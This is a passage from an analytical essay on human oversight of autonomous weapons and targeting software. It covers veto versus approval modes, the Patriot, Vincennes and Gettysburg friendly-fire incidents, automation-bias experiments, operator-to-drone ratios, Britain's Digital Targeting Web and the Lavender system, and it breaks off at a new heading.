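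Blanchard and colleagues answer that assessors should state the background knowledge behind each score. They also mention matrices with overlapping categories or continuous scales, which would avoid sudden jumps such as the one from negligible to high. Stating the evidence would let an outsider see whether two regulators disagree about the test results, which more tests might settle, or about how bad a wrongful strike would be, which more tests wouldn't settle. The scores still wouldn't be objective, since someone must decide whether the evidence is weak.

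Another objection is that assessing the weapon alone exaggerates the danger. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argued in 2018 that common fears about military AI overlook the larger process in which armed forces use weapons, and that the actual risk of civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces was low. Assessments should include checks outside the weapon as responses to risk, but advance planning is less effective for targets that a drone finds after launch.

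Autonomous weapons may also have benefits. They can stop rocket salvos that would overwhelm human operators, and a strict rule could block a weapon that would have spared civilians. Scharre considers supervised defences clearly valuable, but finds the value of unsupervised attack weapons less clear, because a person in a nearby aircraft may be able to approve targets over a short-range link that resists jamming.

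To include such benefits, Blanchard and colleagues add "risk appetite", the amount of risk a community will accept in pursuit of its aims. They suggest estimating it with a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W<sub>x,y</sub> = (I<sub>x</sub> × W<sub>x</sub>) / (C<sub>y</sub> × W<sub>y</sub>)

Here I<sub>x</sub> is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the protection of civilians, and C<sub>y</sub> is how important the competing military interest is in this case. W<sub>x</sub> and W<sub>y</sub> are the general weights the community gives the principle and the military interest. Suppose the general weights are equal, the interference scores 4 and the military interest scores 2. The result is 2, which favours protecting civilians. If the launcher is about to fire on a city and the military interest rises to 8, the result is 0.5, which favours using the drone.

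Blanchard and colleagues assign no numbers, because any numbers would be contentious and could seem arbitrary. The formula suits proportionality better than distinction, because no military advantage permits an attack directed at civilians. Blanchard and colleagues still use distinction as an example of a principle to weigh, but they add that a community may never eliminate the principle.

They want an international forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to decide how much risk is acceptable, but concede that it is difficult to define a global community for this purpose. Who takes part matters a great deal because the people in the farming district would bear much of the risk, while the state that sends the drone would receive most of the benefit.

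## Weapons that fire unless someone stops them

Veto mode, short decision windows and large numbers of weapons per operator are design choices that each make supervision harder. They often appear together because they all save time or staff.

### Why designers choose a veto

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, explains that automatic air defences react to incoming threats faster than a human operator can. It cites an estimate that 89 countries use them. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a parliamentary committee, Watts adds that British forces have relied on air defences against "time-sensitive attacks" for decades, and that Phalanx guns are moved between naval vessels.

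Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres per second comes over the horizon 24 kilometres from a ship. It will hit in 80 seconds. If the radar needs 10 seconds to establish the missile's course, and an interceptor must launch 30 seconds before impact, the crew has 40 seconds to decide. An officer who needs 10 seconds per missile can approve four interceptions. An enemy who works this out will fire eight missiles, or four missiles and some cheap decoys. Sending more targets than the defence can handle is called a saturation attack. In approval mode, the officer is the easiest part of the defence to saturate, while in veto mode the limit is the number of interceptors and how fast the ship can launch them.

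When a ship is under missile attack, the attack determines how long the crew has to stop the ship's weapon from firing. In the farming district, unless the launcher is about to fire or drive away, the time limit is an engineer's choice. The engineer could have chosen ten minutes or no countdown.

Staff shortages are another reason to use weapons that fire unless someone stops them. A remotely piloted drone occupies at least one trained person for its whole flight, and armed forces would like that person to handle several drones. The Register (2018) described a British project that aimed to let one person supervise four drone missions at once. Software that acts without waiting for an operator's answer makes this easier, though it may do so by reducing how much the operator supervises each mission.

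### The loss of a British Tornado

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, entered service in the early 1980s. The psychologist John Hawley, who worked on it for several decades, wrote for CNAS (2017) that it was among the first American systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat. The system has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode, in which it can fire unless its crew intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

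The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry in enough detail to reconstruct most of what happened.

The problems began well before the encounter, because the battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own. Without a data link, the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

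The battery also had trouble receiving codes for "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a system in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded radio query. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery. It could still send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado didn't answer them, probably because its IFF had lost power. Some such power failures triggered no cockpit warning, and the crew had checked their switches, so they had no reason to suspect a fault. Investigators inferred the fault largely from the missing replies, and Scott McCarthy, who analysed the accident in an MIT thesis, calls it "presumed".

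Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by characteristics such as their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. They queried it, got no answer, and had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's two airmen instantly.

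The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. The two figures needn't conflict, because the longer interval includes the missile's flight and perhaps some time before the crew had to choose.

The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but neglected false alarms and the particular weapons Iraq had. A press report in the AI Incident Database calls the crew inexperienced, while the official summary says they were "fully trained". Both could be true, given what the training left out.

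According to the summary, the crew launched the missile. The Tornado case is therefore poor evidence against veto mode in the strict sense, because a human decided to fire. The crew could have prevented the attack, but they lacked the information to see that they should. They had a minute to get that information, but their training discouraged them from using the time.

### The loss of an American F/A-18

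On 2 April, eleven days later, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, during a bombing run near Karbala. CBS News reported at the time that it was the third known case in the war of a Patriot failing to tell friend from enemy. In the other case, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

This time the software classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and at a command centre all made the same mistake. Having three groups offered little protection, presumably because they relied on much the same radar data.

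Accounts of the final decision differ. The AI Incident Database records that the pilot died "upon approval to fire". Scharre gives a different account in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado incident, units kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the supposed missile appeared, the command centre ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

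If Scharre's account is right, an order that people understood as preparation in effect authorized the weapon to fire. The weapon was already set to attack, and only standby was stopping it. Once it left standby, it could fire without the crew's approval, and they had almost no time to veto. A drone crew could make the same mistake with a "master arm" switch if the software already had permission to attack. Designers can prevent this by requiring a separate command to fire each time a launcher leaves standby, which adds a delay of a few seconds.

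### What the inquiries and John Hawley concluded

Ivor Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told the British Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause. The contributory factors listed by the British inquiry included the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine, training, isolation of the battery, IFF faults, and planning of air routes. The narrower American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If the crew shot down the Tornado while following procedures, that suggests the procedures were flawed.

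The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success over the whole campaign. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But the board also found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators were trained to trust the software. That protocol would suit heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq nine missiles arrived over thirty days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

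A system can be very accurate and still kill the wrong people when real targets are rare. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, but Hawley (2007) calculates in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that those two aircraft made up 18% of the eleven Patriot engagements by American units. At that error rate, holding fire on unchecked targets would leave 4.5 real missiles unengaged for each aircraft spared, compared with 19 at the 5% rate in the earlier example with eight tracks. Some commanders might still have chosen to fire because they feared chemical warheads, but the trade-off was now far from the one the designers had in mind.

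Hawley's report came out of a request from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss. Vane was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among operators and their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traced both to decisions other people had made years earlier.

In Hawley's account, the chain begins with "undisciplined automation". Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without working out what those tasks were, whether people could perform them, or how to train people for them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades didn't fully correct this, and the crews' training didn't include warnings about it. Riggs (2004) had already asked, in the local television investigation *Blue On Blue*, whether chronic problems with the system contributed to White's death, and Hawley's findings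 make it more plausible that they did.

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 encouraged a culture of trusting it without question. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions. Over 25 years, engineers added automation in small steps, and the crew's job changed from operating a weapon to supervising one, but the Army didn't change its training or procedures to match.

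Hawley recommended dividing the work differently so that soldiers made the firing decisions in practice and not only in name, and building more expert crews. He did not consider "uncritical acquiescence" to the machine's recommendation effective control. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more awareness and control of engagements, and wanted training scenarios to include surprises.

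The board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, which complicates this advice. Automatic fire would be more valuable against more missiles, but also more dangerous with more friendly aircraft in the air. A crew could change modes as the threat changes, but crews can lose track of which mode they are in, as in the F/A-18 case. Better data links and IFF would help in either mode, so they are probably the safest investment. The board was puzzled that the military had seen Mode 4 perform badly in many exercises but never found the resolve to fix it.

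### Experiments on consent and exception

Automation researchers call approval mode "management by consent" and veto mode "management by exception". Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper (2002) compared them in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles*. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones, working under manual control, by consent and by exception. The software's recommendations were always correct for half of the participants and correct 95% of the time for the other half. Nobody told the participants which group they were in.

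Performance was clearly better under management by consent than under manual control or management by exception. Manual control left people too much to do, and management by exception let the software act before they had dealt with its proposals. The effects on workload, situation awareness and trust varied with the number of drones and the reliability of the software.

The result fits the arithmetic of unchecked targets, but the study was small. Only six people worked with the unreliable software, and each had few errors to catch because only one recommendation in twenty was wrong. The simulation also didn't reproduce a saturation attack, where waiting for consent does the most harm. The study supports choosing consent for a search with a few drones, but it provides little evidence about a ship facing eight missiles.

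Consent can also fail, as Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter (2001) showed in *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems*. They asked 30 airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 757 to fly eight simulated descents while air traffic controllers gave them instructions. Each descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction included goals that the aircraft couldn't meet together, or the instruction was fine but the flight computer was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse or correct what the automation proposed.

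The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the computer misapplied a sound instruction, and they were most likely to overlook an error when the automation did more than they expected. A pilot who asks for one change checks for that change and may not look for a second.

The officer in the farming district could approve an attack on a launcher in this way without noticing that the drone's plan includes a second strike on a vehicle beside it. The officer would have meant to approve only the strike on the launcher, but the software would treat the approval as covering both. Requiring separate approval for each object would reduce this problem but use more of the decision window.

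These pilots were experienced, and their own lives would have depended on the automation in a real descent, so it is hard to blame carelessness. Olson and Sarter also built a conflict into every descent. Errors in actual use are much rarer and therefore probably harder to notice, so the experiment may understate the problem.

### How many drones can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, estimate the number of machines one person can handle from two times. Neglect time, T<sub>n</sub>, is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time, T<sub>i</sub>, is how long a person must then spend on it. The number of machines, known as fan-out, is

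N = T<sub>n</sub> / T<sub>i</sub> + 1

If a drone can search for 90 seconds unattended and then needs 30 seconds of the officer's time, the officer can handle 90/30 + 1 = 4 drones. While one has the officer's attention, the other three are searching.

Mary Cummings and colleagues pointed out that machines also wait for the operator, because two may need help at the same time or the operator may not have noticed that one does. They added this waiting time to T<sub>i</sub>. If each drone waits 30 seconds on average, the estimate drops to 90/60 + 1 = 2.5, so the officer can manage two.

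In veto mode, a drone fires by default and never has to wait for an answer, so a manufacturer could count its whole flight as neglect time. With a forty-minute flight and 30 seconds to set it up, the formula gives 2,400/30 + 1 = 81 drones that one officer can "supervise". The number rises because the drones no longer need the officer's judgment, even though the officer is no better at judging targets. A high ratio of drones to operators therefore means little unless one knows what "performs acceptably" covers.

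In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested how many missiles one operator could supervise. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them when urgent targets appeared. With 16 missiles, the operators' performance on three measures and their awareness of the situation fell significantly. Performance also deteriorated when operators were busy more than about 70% of the time.

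That threshold makes the original estimate of four drones look optimistic. Four drones that each need 30 seconds of attention every two minutes keep the officer busy 100% of the time. Three take 75%, which is slightly too much, and two take 50%. The participants in the simulation managed more missiles because each one needed little attention, and they were choosing where to send weapons rather than deciding from video whether a warm object was a truck.

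How often software prompts its operators also matters. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), Cummings, Andrew Clare and Christin Hart had software prompt operators to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Rapid prompting could raise operators' workload and make the whole system perform worse. A designer who shortens the interval to give operators more control may therefore make it harder for them to exercise that control.

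Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker (2023) reported a more encouraging result in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* In the final field exercise of OFFSET, a US military research programme, one commander directed a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones at an urban training site. The commander completed the missions, although estimates of the commander's workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload. This commander could therefore supervise the swarm, but belonged to the team that built the system, gave orders to groups, and did not have to judge a hundred possible targets.

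The reported ratio of operators to drones varies widely. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit using software from the company Swarmer typically flew one reconnaissance drone and two that carried small bombs. Three people ran the three drones, a job that would have taken nine without the software. In January 2025, Sweden's government and the manufacturer Saab presented software meant to let soldiers control up to 100 drones at once. A year later, Chinese state television reported a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones.

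The Ukrainian figure is by far the lowest and the only one that comes from regular combat. The Swedish and Chinese figures come from parties with an interest in impressing buyers or adversaries, and neither measures how many attacks a person could examine. If 100 drones each find one possible target in the same ten minutes, a lone supervisor has six seconds for each target, or three seconds with 200 drones. A swarm that only takes photographs could work well with so little time for review. For an armed swarm, a more useful figure would be how many proposed attacks reach one person per minute at the busiest moment.

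### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

The same pressure for speed is shaping systems that connect weapons but aren't weapons themselves. Britain's Digital Targeting Web will link "sensors" that find possible targets, "deciders" who choose a response and "effectors" that carry it out. The government announced £1 billion for it in 2025 and promised a first version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a study by the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes the project's leaders as aiming to work "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries".

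In November 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that official slides on the project contained the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". The public descriptions are milder. In a May 2026 briefing, POST called the Web a decision support system for human operators, and the ministry has said the Web will help people make and prioritise decisions.

These descriptions may be compatible, depending on which steps run by default. Few people would object if software passed radar data to a headquarters, or found the nearest available weapon, without anyone approving each message. But if the phrase covered the decision to attack, it would describe veto mode or an even weaker form of human control.

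Human oversight would be weaker if "exception" meant a case that the software refers to a person, because the officer would not be told about the other cases. The Tornado met every criterion in Patriot's software for an anti-radiation missile, so a filter that referred only doubtful classifications would not have referred it.

POST gives two hypothetical examples of the Web in use. In one, a ship detects drones approaching a base, and people at a headquarters confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot the drones down. In the other, a radar detects a suspected tank, a reconnaissance drone confirms its position, and the system matches it to the best nearby weapon. The second example ends before anyone decides to attack, so it doesn't show whether a person would have to approve the attack. RUSI recommends that the ministry publish the Web's reference architecture and standards, mainly to help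 industry and the armed forces connect their systems. Publication could also let outsiders see where humans make decisions.

In May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* quoted the armed forces minister, Al Carns, as saying that there must be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". A weapon with that ability needs the hardware and software for unsupervised attacks from the start, whatever mode it normally uses. Human approval is then a setting, and how well it works as a safeguard depends largely on who may change it and how quickly.

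Outside scrutiny of such choices has been intermittent. The Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) show that its ethics advisory panel met that December for the first time since February. The Bureau reports that the panel has not met again.

Speed has military value, and RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* argues that faster targeting requires armed forces to delegate authority as well as buy technology, while keeping robust safeguards. They can save time and still have a person decide by delegating to a more junior officer. Letting software decide saves more time, but whether that is necessary depends on how many targets arrive at once.

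Ukraine's digital ministry said that DELTA, a comparable network, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. If an officer spent ten minutes examining each one, the work would take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. Examining five candidates for every strike would take about 208 shifts. This would require many officers, but not an impossible number for an army at war. There is time for humans to approve even thousands of strikes spread over a day, but there may not be when eight missiles approach one ship in the same minute.

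## Displays and target recommendations that are hard to check

Ten minutes to decide on a strike is of little use to an officer who has no information to examine. A weapon can stay in approval mode, with a person consenting to every attack, even if its designers remove the information that person would need to refuse a bad one. The weapon would still satisfy a rule that requires only human approval.

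### What an approval screen can leave out

A display can show the operator a conclusion without the evidence for it. In the farming district, the drone's console might display a map symbol labelled "launcher" beside an "approve" button. The officer can check that the symbol lies inside the permitted area, but not that the object is a launcher. A picture helps only if it includes the details that would reveal a mistake. If the software crops the image tightly around the vehicle, the officer may not see the farm workers loading it with grain.

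A less obvious defect of a bare confidence score is that its meaning depends on how common real targets are. Suppose engineers tested the software on a set of objects of which half were launchers, and 87% of the objects with a certain score turned out to be launchers, which is odds of about 6.7 to 1. In the farming district, only one warm object in fifty is a launcher, so the odds before looking are 1 to 49. If launchers and trucks each look the same there as they did in the test, the odds for an object with that score are 6.7 to 49, a probability of about 12%, but the screen would still show 87%. To correct the score, an officer needs to know the make-up of the test set and have some estimate of how common launchers are in the district, and a console rarely has room to show either.

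When an officer approves targets in batches, one decision authorises many attacks. If a console lists 20 objects, each with an independent 95% chance of being a launcher, the chance that the whole list is right is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. On average, an officer who approves the whole list authorises one wrongful attack. Checking three entries at random would miss a single wrong one 85% of the time. Factories accept batches of bolts on samples like this because they can replace a faulty bolt, but a wrongful attack can't be undone. A safer console would let officers approve only the entries they had opened.

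The age of the data matters because a target can move or change after the data is collected. A truck driving at 50 kilometres per hour covers more than three kilometres in four minutes. A building stays in place, but its use can change, so a year-old record of who occupies it may be dangerously out of date even if the satellite photograph still matches. If a console merges several sources and shows only the time of its last update, a new photograph can make an old judgment about the building look recent.

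### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airport. Seven minutes later, the cruiser's missiles destroyed the Airbus and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key himself, believing the target was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

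The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides the ship's missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the data on Aegis's tapes with the crew's reports. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet inside its assigned air corridor. But in the last half-minute or so before he decided to fire, Rogers heard that it was descending towards his ship.

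Rogers and his advisers followed the battle on four large screens, which showed each aircraft's position, course and speed. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so a climbing airliner and a diving fighter looked much the same. Altitude appeared on a small text display at each console. Rogers did not normally use his, because he thought his operators read theirs better. His air-warfare adviser had one directly in front of him but did not look at it before passing on an operator's report that the aircraft was descending. The investigators suggested that the operator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling.

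The label "F-14" had an equally weak basis. An operator had sent the aircraft an IFF query, using a device that picked up replies from a set distance. He had to adjust that distance by hand to follow a moving aircraft, and he left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds. By then the device was probably still picking up replies from near Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The main tracking system never recorded that code for the airliner, but another operator attached the label "F-14" to its symbol on the large screen. The screen did not show that the label rested on one brief reading.

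The screen also showed the air corridor, 20 nautical miles wide, as a single line. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the centre, well within the corridor. Rogers thought airliners kept to the centreline and took the deviation as a sign of hostility. He might not have made this mistake if the screen had shown the corridor's edges.

The US Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a further explanation for the report of a descent. In its account, the ship's computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to an American jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The 1988 inquiry ruled out a different fault, that two aircraft had shared the number 4131. Its timeline records an operator calling up track 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when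 that aircraft was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The ship's report afterwards gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, though the tapes recorded about 380. The mix-up therefore seems quite likely, and a display that alerted the crew to the change of number could have prevented it.

The Vincennes is a poor example of automation bias because the crew trusted one another's reports over the system's data, which was correct. The US Department of Defense inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on that data. It attributed some of the errors to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. Better displays can make contrary evidence harder to miss, though they can't remove the expectations.

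The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have settled whether the aircraft was hostile, since it had not responded to repeated warnings and was flying straight at the ship. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the aircraft climbing and judged it harmless, which supports Crist's view, although the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship.

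Crowe nonetheless wanted vital data on the large screens so that commanders wouldn't have to shift their attention between displays. The inquiry recommended an option to show altitude on those screens and a way to make the IFF device follow the selected aircraft. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

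### The USS Gettysburg

Another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman during a night of attacks by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. One missile destroyed the first jet after its two airmen had ejected. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

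To recognise friendly aircraft, the cruiser relied mainly on IFF and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both systems had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times (2025), citing the Navy's investigation, reports that Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening and that the crew had tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The investigators blamed, in part, an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

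TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes passages saying that the crew's IFF picture was sometimes "stale" and that replies in one IFF mode sometimes did not appear at all. The operators on duty did not know that IFF had failed, so a friendly jet whose reply the system had lost would have looked to them the same as an object that had sent none. A missing reply had also misled the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado.

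A display could help by showing when the system last received a valid reply from *any* aircraft. If a carrier's jets are landing nearby and the system has logged no replies for ten minutes, the system is most likely broken. With that display, the crew would have known that a missing reply meant very little. They would still have had to decide quickly, and the display would not have identified the jets.

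The Navy mostly blamed people. Its investigators found that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also faulted others in the crew for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough, and poor cohesion in the strike group, but does not mention displays.

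The cruiser had practised too little with the carrier, having spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its group. But a senior officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF fault affected ships "across the board", so retraining one crew would not have fixed it. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Much of the published investigation is redacted, so outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

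The attempt to stop the firing also failed. The officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The two launches were about a minute apart, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet.

### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Accident investigations can't show how often people would accept a bad recommendation, because they cover only cases that ended badly. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot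 gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random and contradicted the first answer half the time. Participants did not know this, though the robot's introduction warned that it could be wrong.

| | University sample, in person | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
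| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct answers after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants took the task seriously enough to be more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. The robot's human appearance made little difference, so removing the face from an interface will not do much to stop people from deferring to the machine. In the online experiment, people changed their identification 67.9% of the time when an expressive humanoid disagreed and 65.1% of the time when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

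Once the symbol had disappeared, participants had only their memory to check the robot's answer against. Deferring is sensible for someone who is unsure and believes the adviser is better, and the online participants did rate the robots as more capable than themselves. Their mistake was to believe this without any evidence of the robots' accuracy. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that they did not recruit people with relevant expertise. The percentages therefore don't indicate how often a trained officer would defer, but they show how persuasive a confident answer can be when nobody knows its error rate.

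Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a task closer to air defence to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own side. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others that it was still being tested.

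Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer, so it is not directly comparable with Holbrook's results. If half the advice disagreed with the first answer, and people changed only then, the rate after disagreement would be 46%. Harder rounds raised the rate of changed answers by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an algorithm, and a description of thorough testing raised it by 1.7 points.

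People with a modest background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after an algorithm's advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% for people with a modest background, and 16% at the top. They interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. If so, a short introductory course could make officers more likely to defer than no course.

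That conclusion calls for caution because few people scored near the top of the index, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions perfectly. Some of the advice was also correct, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. The results are therefore clearer evidence of who follows algorithmic advice than of who relies on it too much.

People may resist machines more when a question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned the robot's moral understanding, and none of those it advised reported following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But these are self-reports, and few people would describe themselves as following blindly. The danger in targeting may be that a moral question looks technical. "Is this a launcher?" seems like a question a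 machine might be best at answering, even when someone's life depends on the answer.

### Do explanations help?

To make recommendations easier to check, software can give reasons, for example by highlighting the part of an image that led to the label, but this has had mixed results in civilian tasks. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from software about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

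In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. They made little difference when the maze was easy.

One test of a weapon's display is whether it lets the officer check a target recommendation. An explanation such as "vehicle shape matches launcher, 91%" only restates the conclusion and gives the officer no way to check it. If the drone outlines the supposed launch tube and shows the same outline on photographs of a launcher and of a grain truck with its auger raised, the officer can compare the target with both.

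Designers can also change when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make meals healthier with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some received it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. Holbrook and colleagues suggest similar measures for decisions about lethal force. Yet their own participants had already chosen an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first probably helps most when people can recheck the evidence afterwards.

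### Lavender

Decision support systems are not autonomous weapons, because a person still has to order each attack. But their recommendations are also hard to check, and armed forces have used them on a far larger scale.

The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that the journalist Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine in April 2024. His account rests on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. According to them, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. Officers set the score threshold, and lowering it produced more targets without any new intelligence about the people added.

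The officers said that the army examined several hundred of the names, found about 90% to be correct, and then gave sweeping approval to use the lists for junior militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check mainly confirmed that the target was a man. It would catch a woman marked by mistake but miss a male police officer or civil defence worker whose phone use resembled a militant's. The officers said that Lavender did mark such men by mistake.

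If the 90% figure were right and applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been wrongly marked, though not necessarily attacked. The officers also said that a separate system alerted them when a suspect entered his home, but that the strike sometimes came much later, after he had left and while his family was still there.

In a statement that The Guardian published, the Israeli army denied the central claim, saying it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal criteria.

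Both sides therefore agree that the database exists and that intelligence staff used it. They disagree about whether it scored people and how carefully anyone checked the results. Some officers say they spent 20 seconds on the independent examination that the rules require. The existence of that requirement doesn't prove them wrong, but six anonymous witnesses can't establish what happened across an entire army. Records of how long analysts kept each file open and how often they rejected a name would settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published any.

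### Maven and the school in Minab

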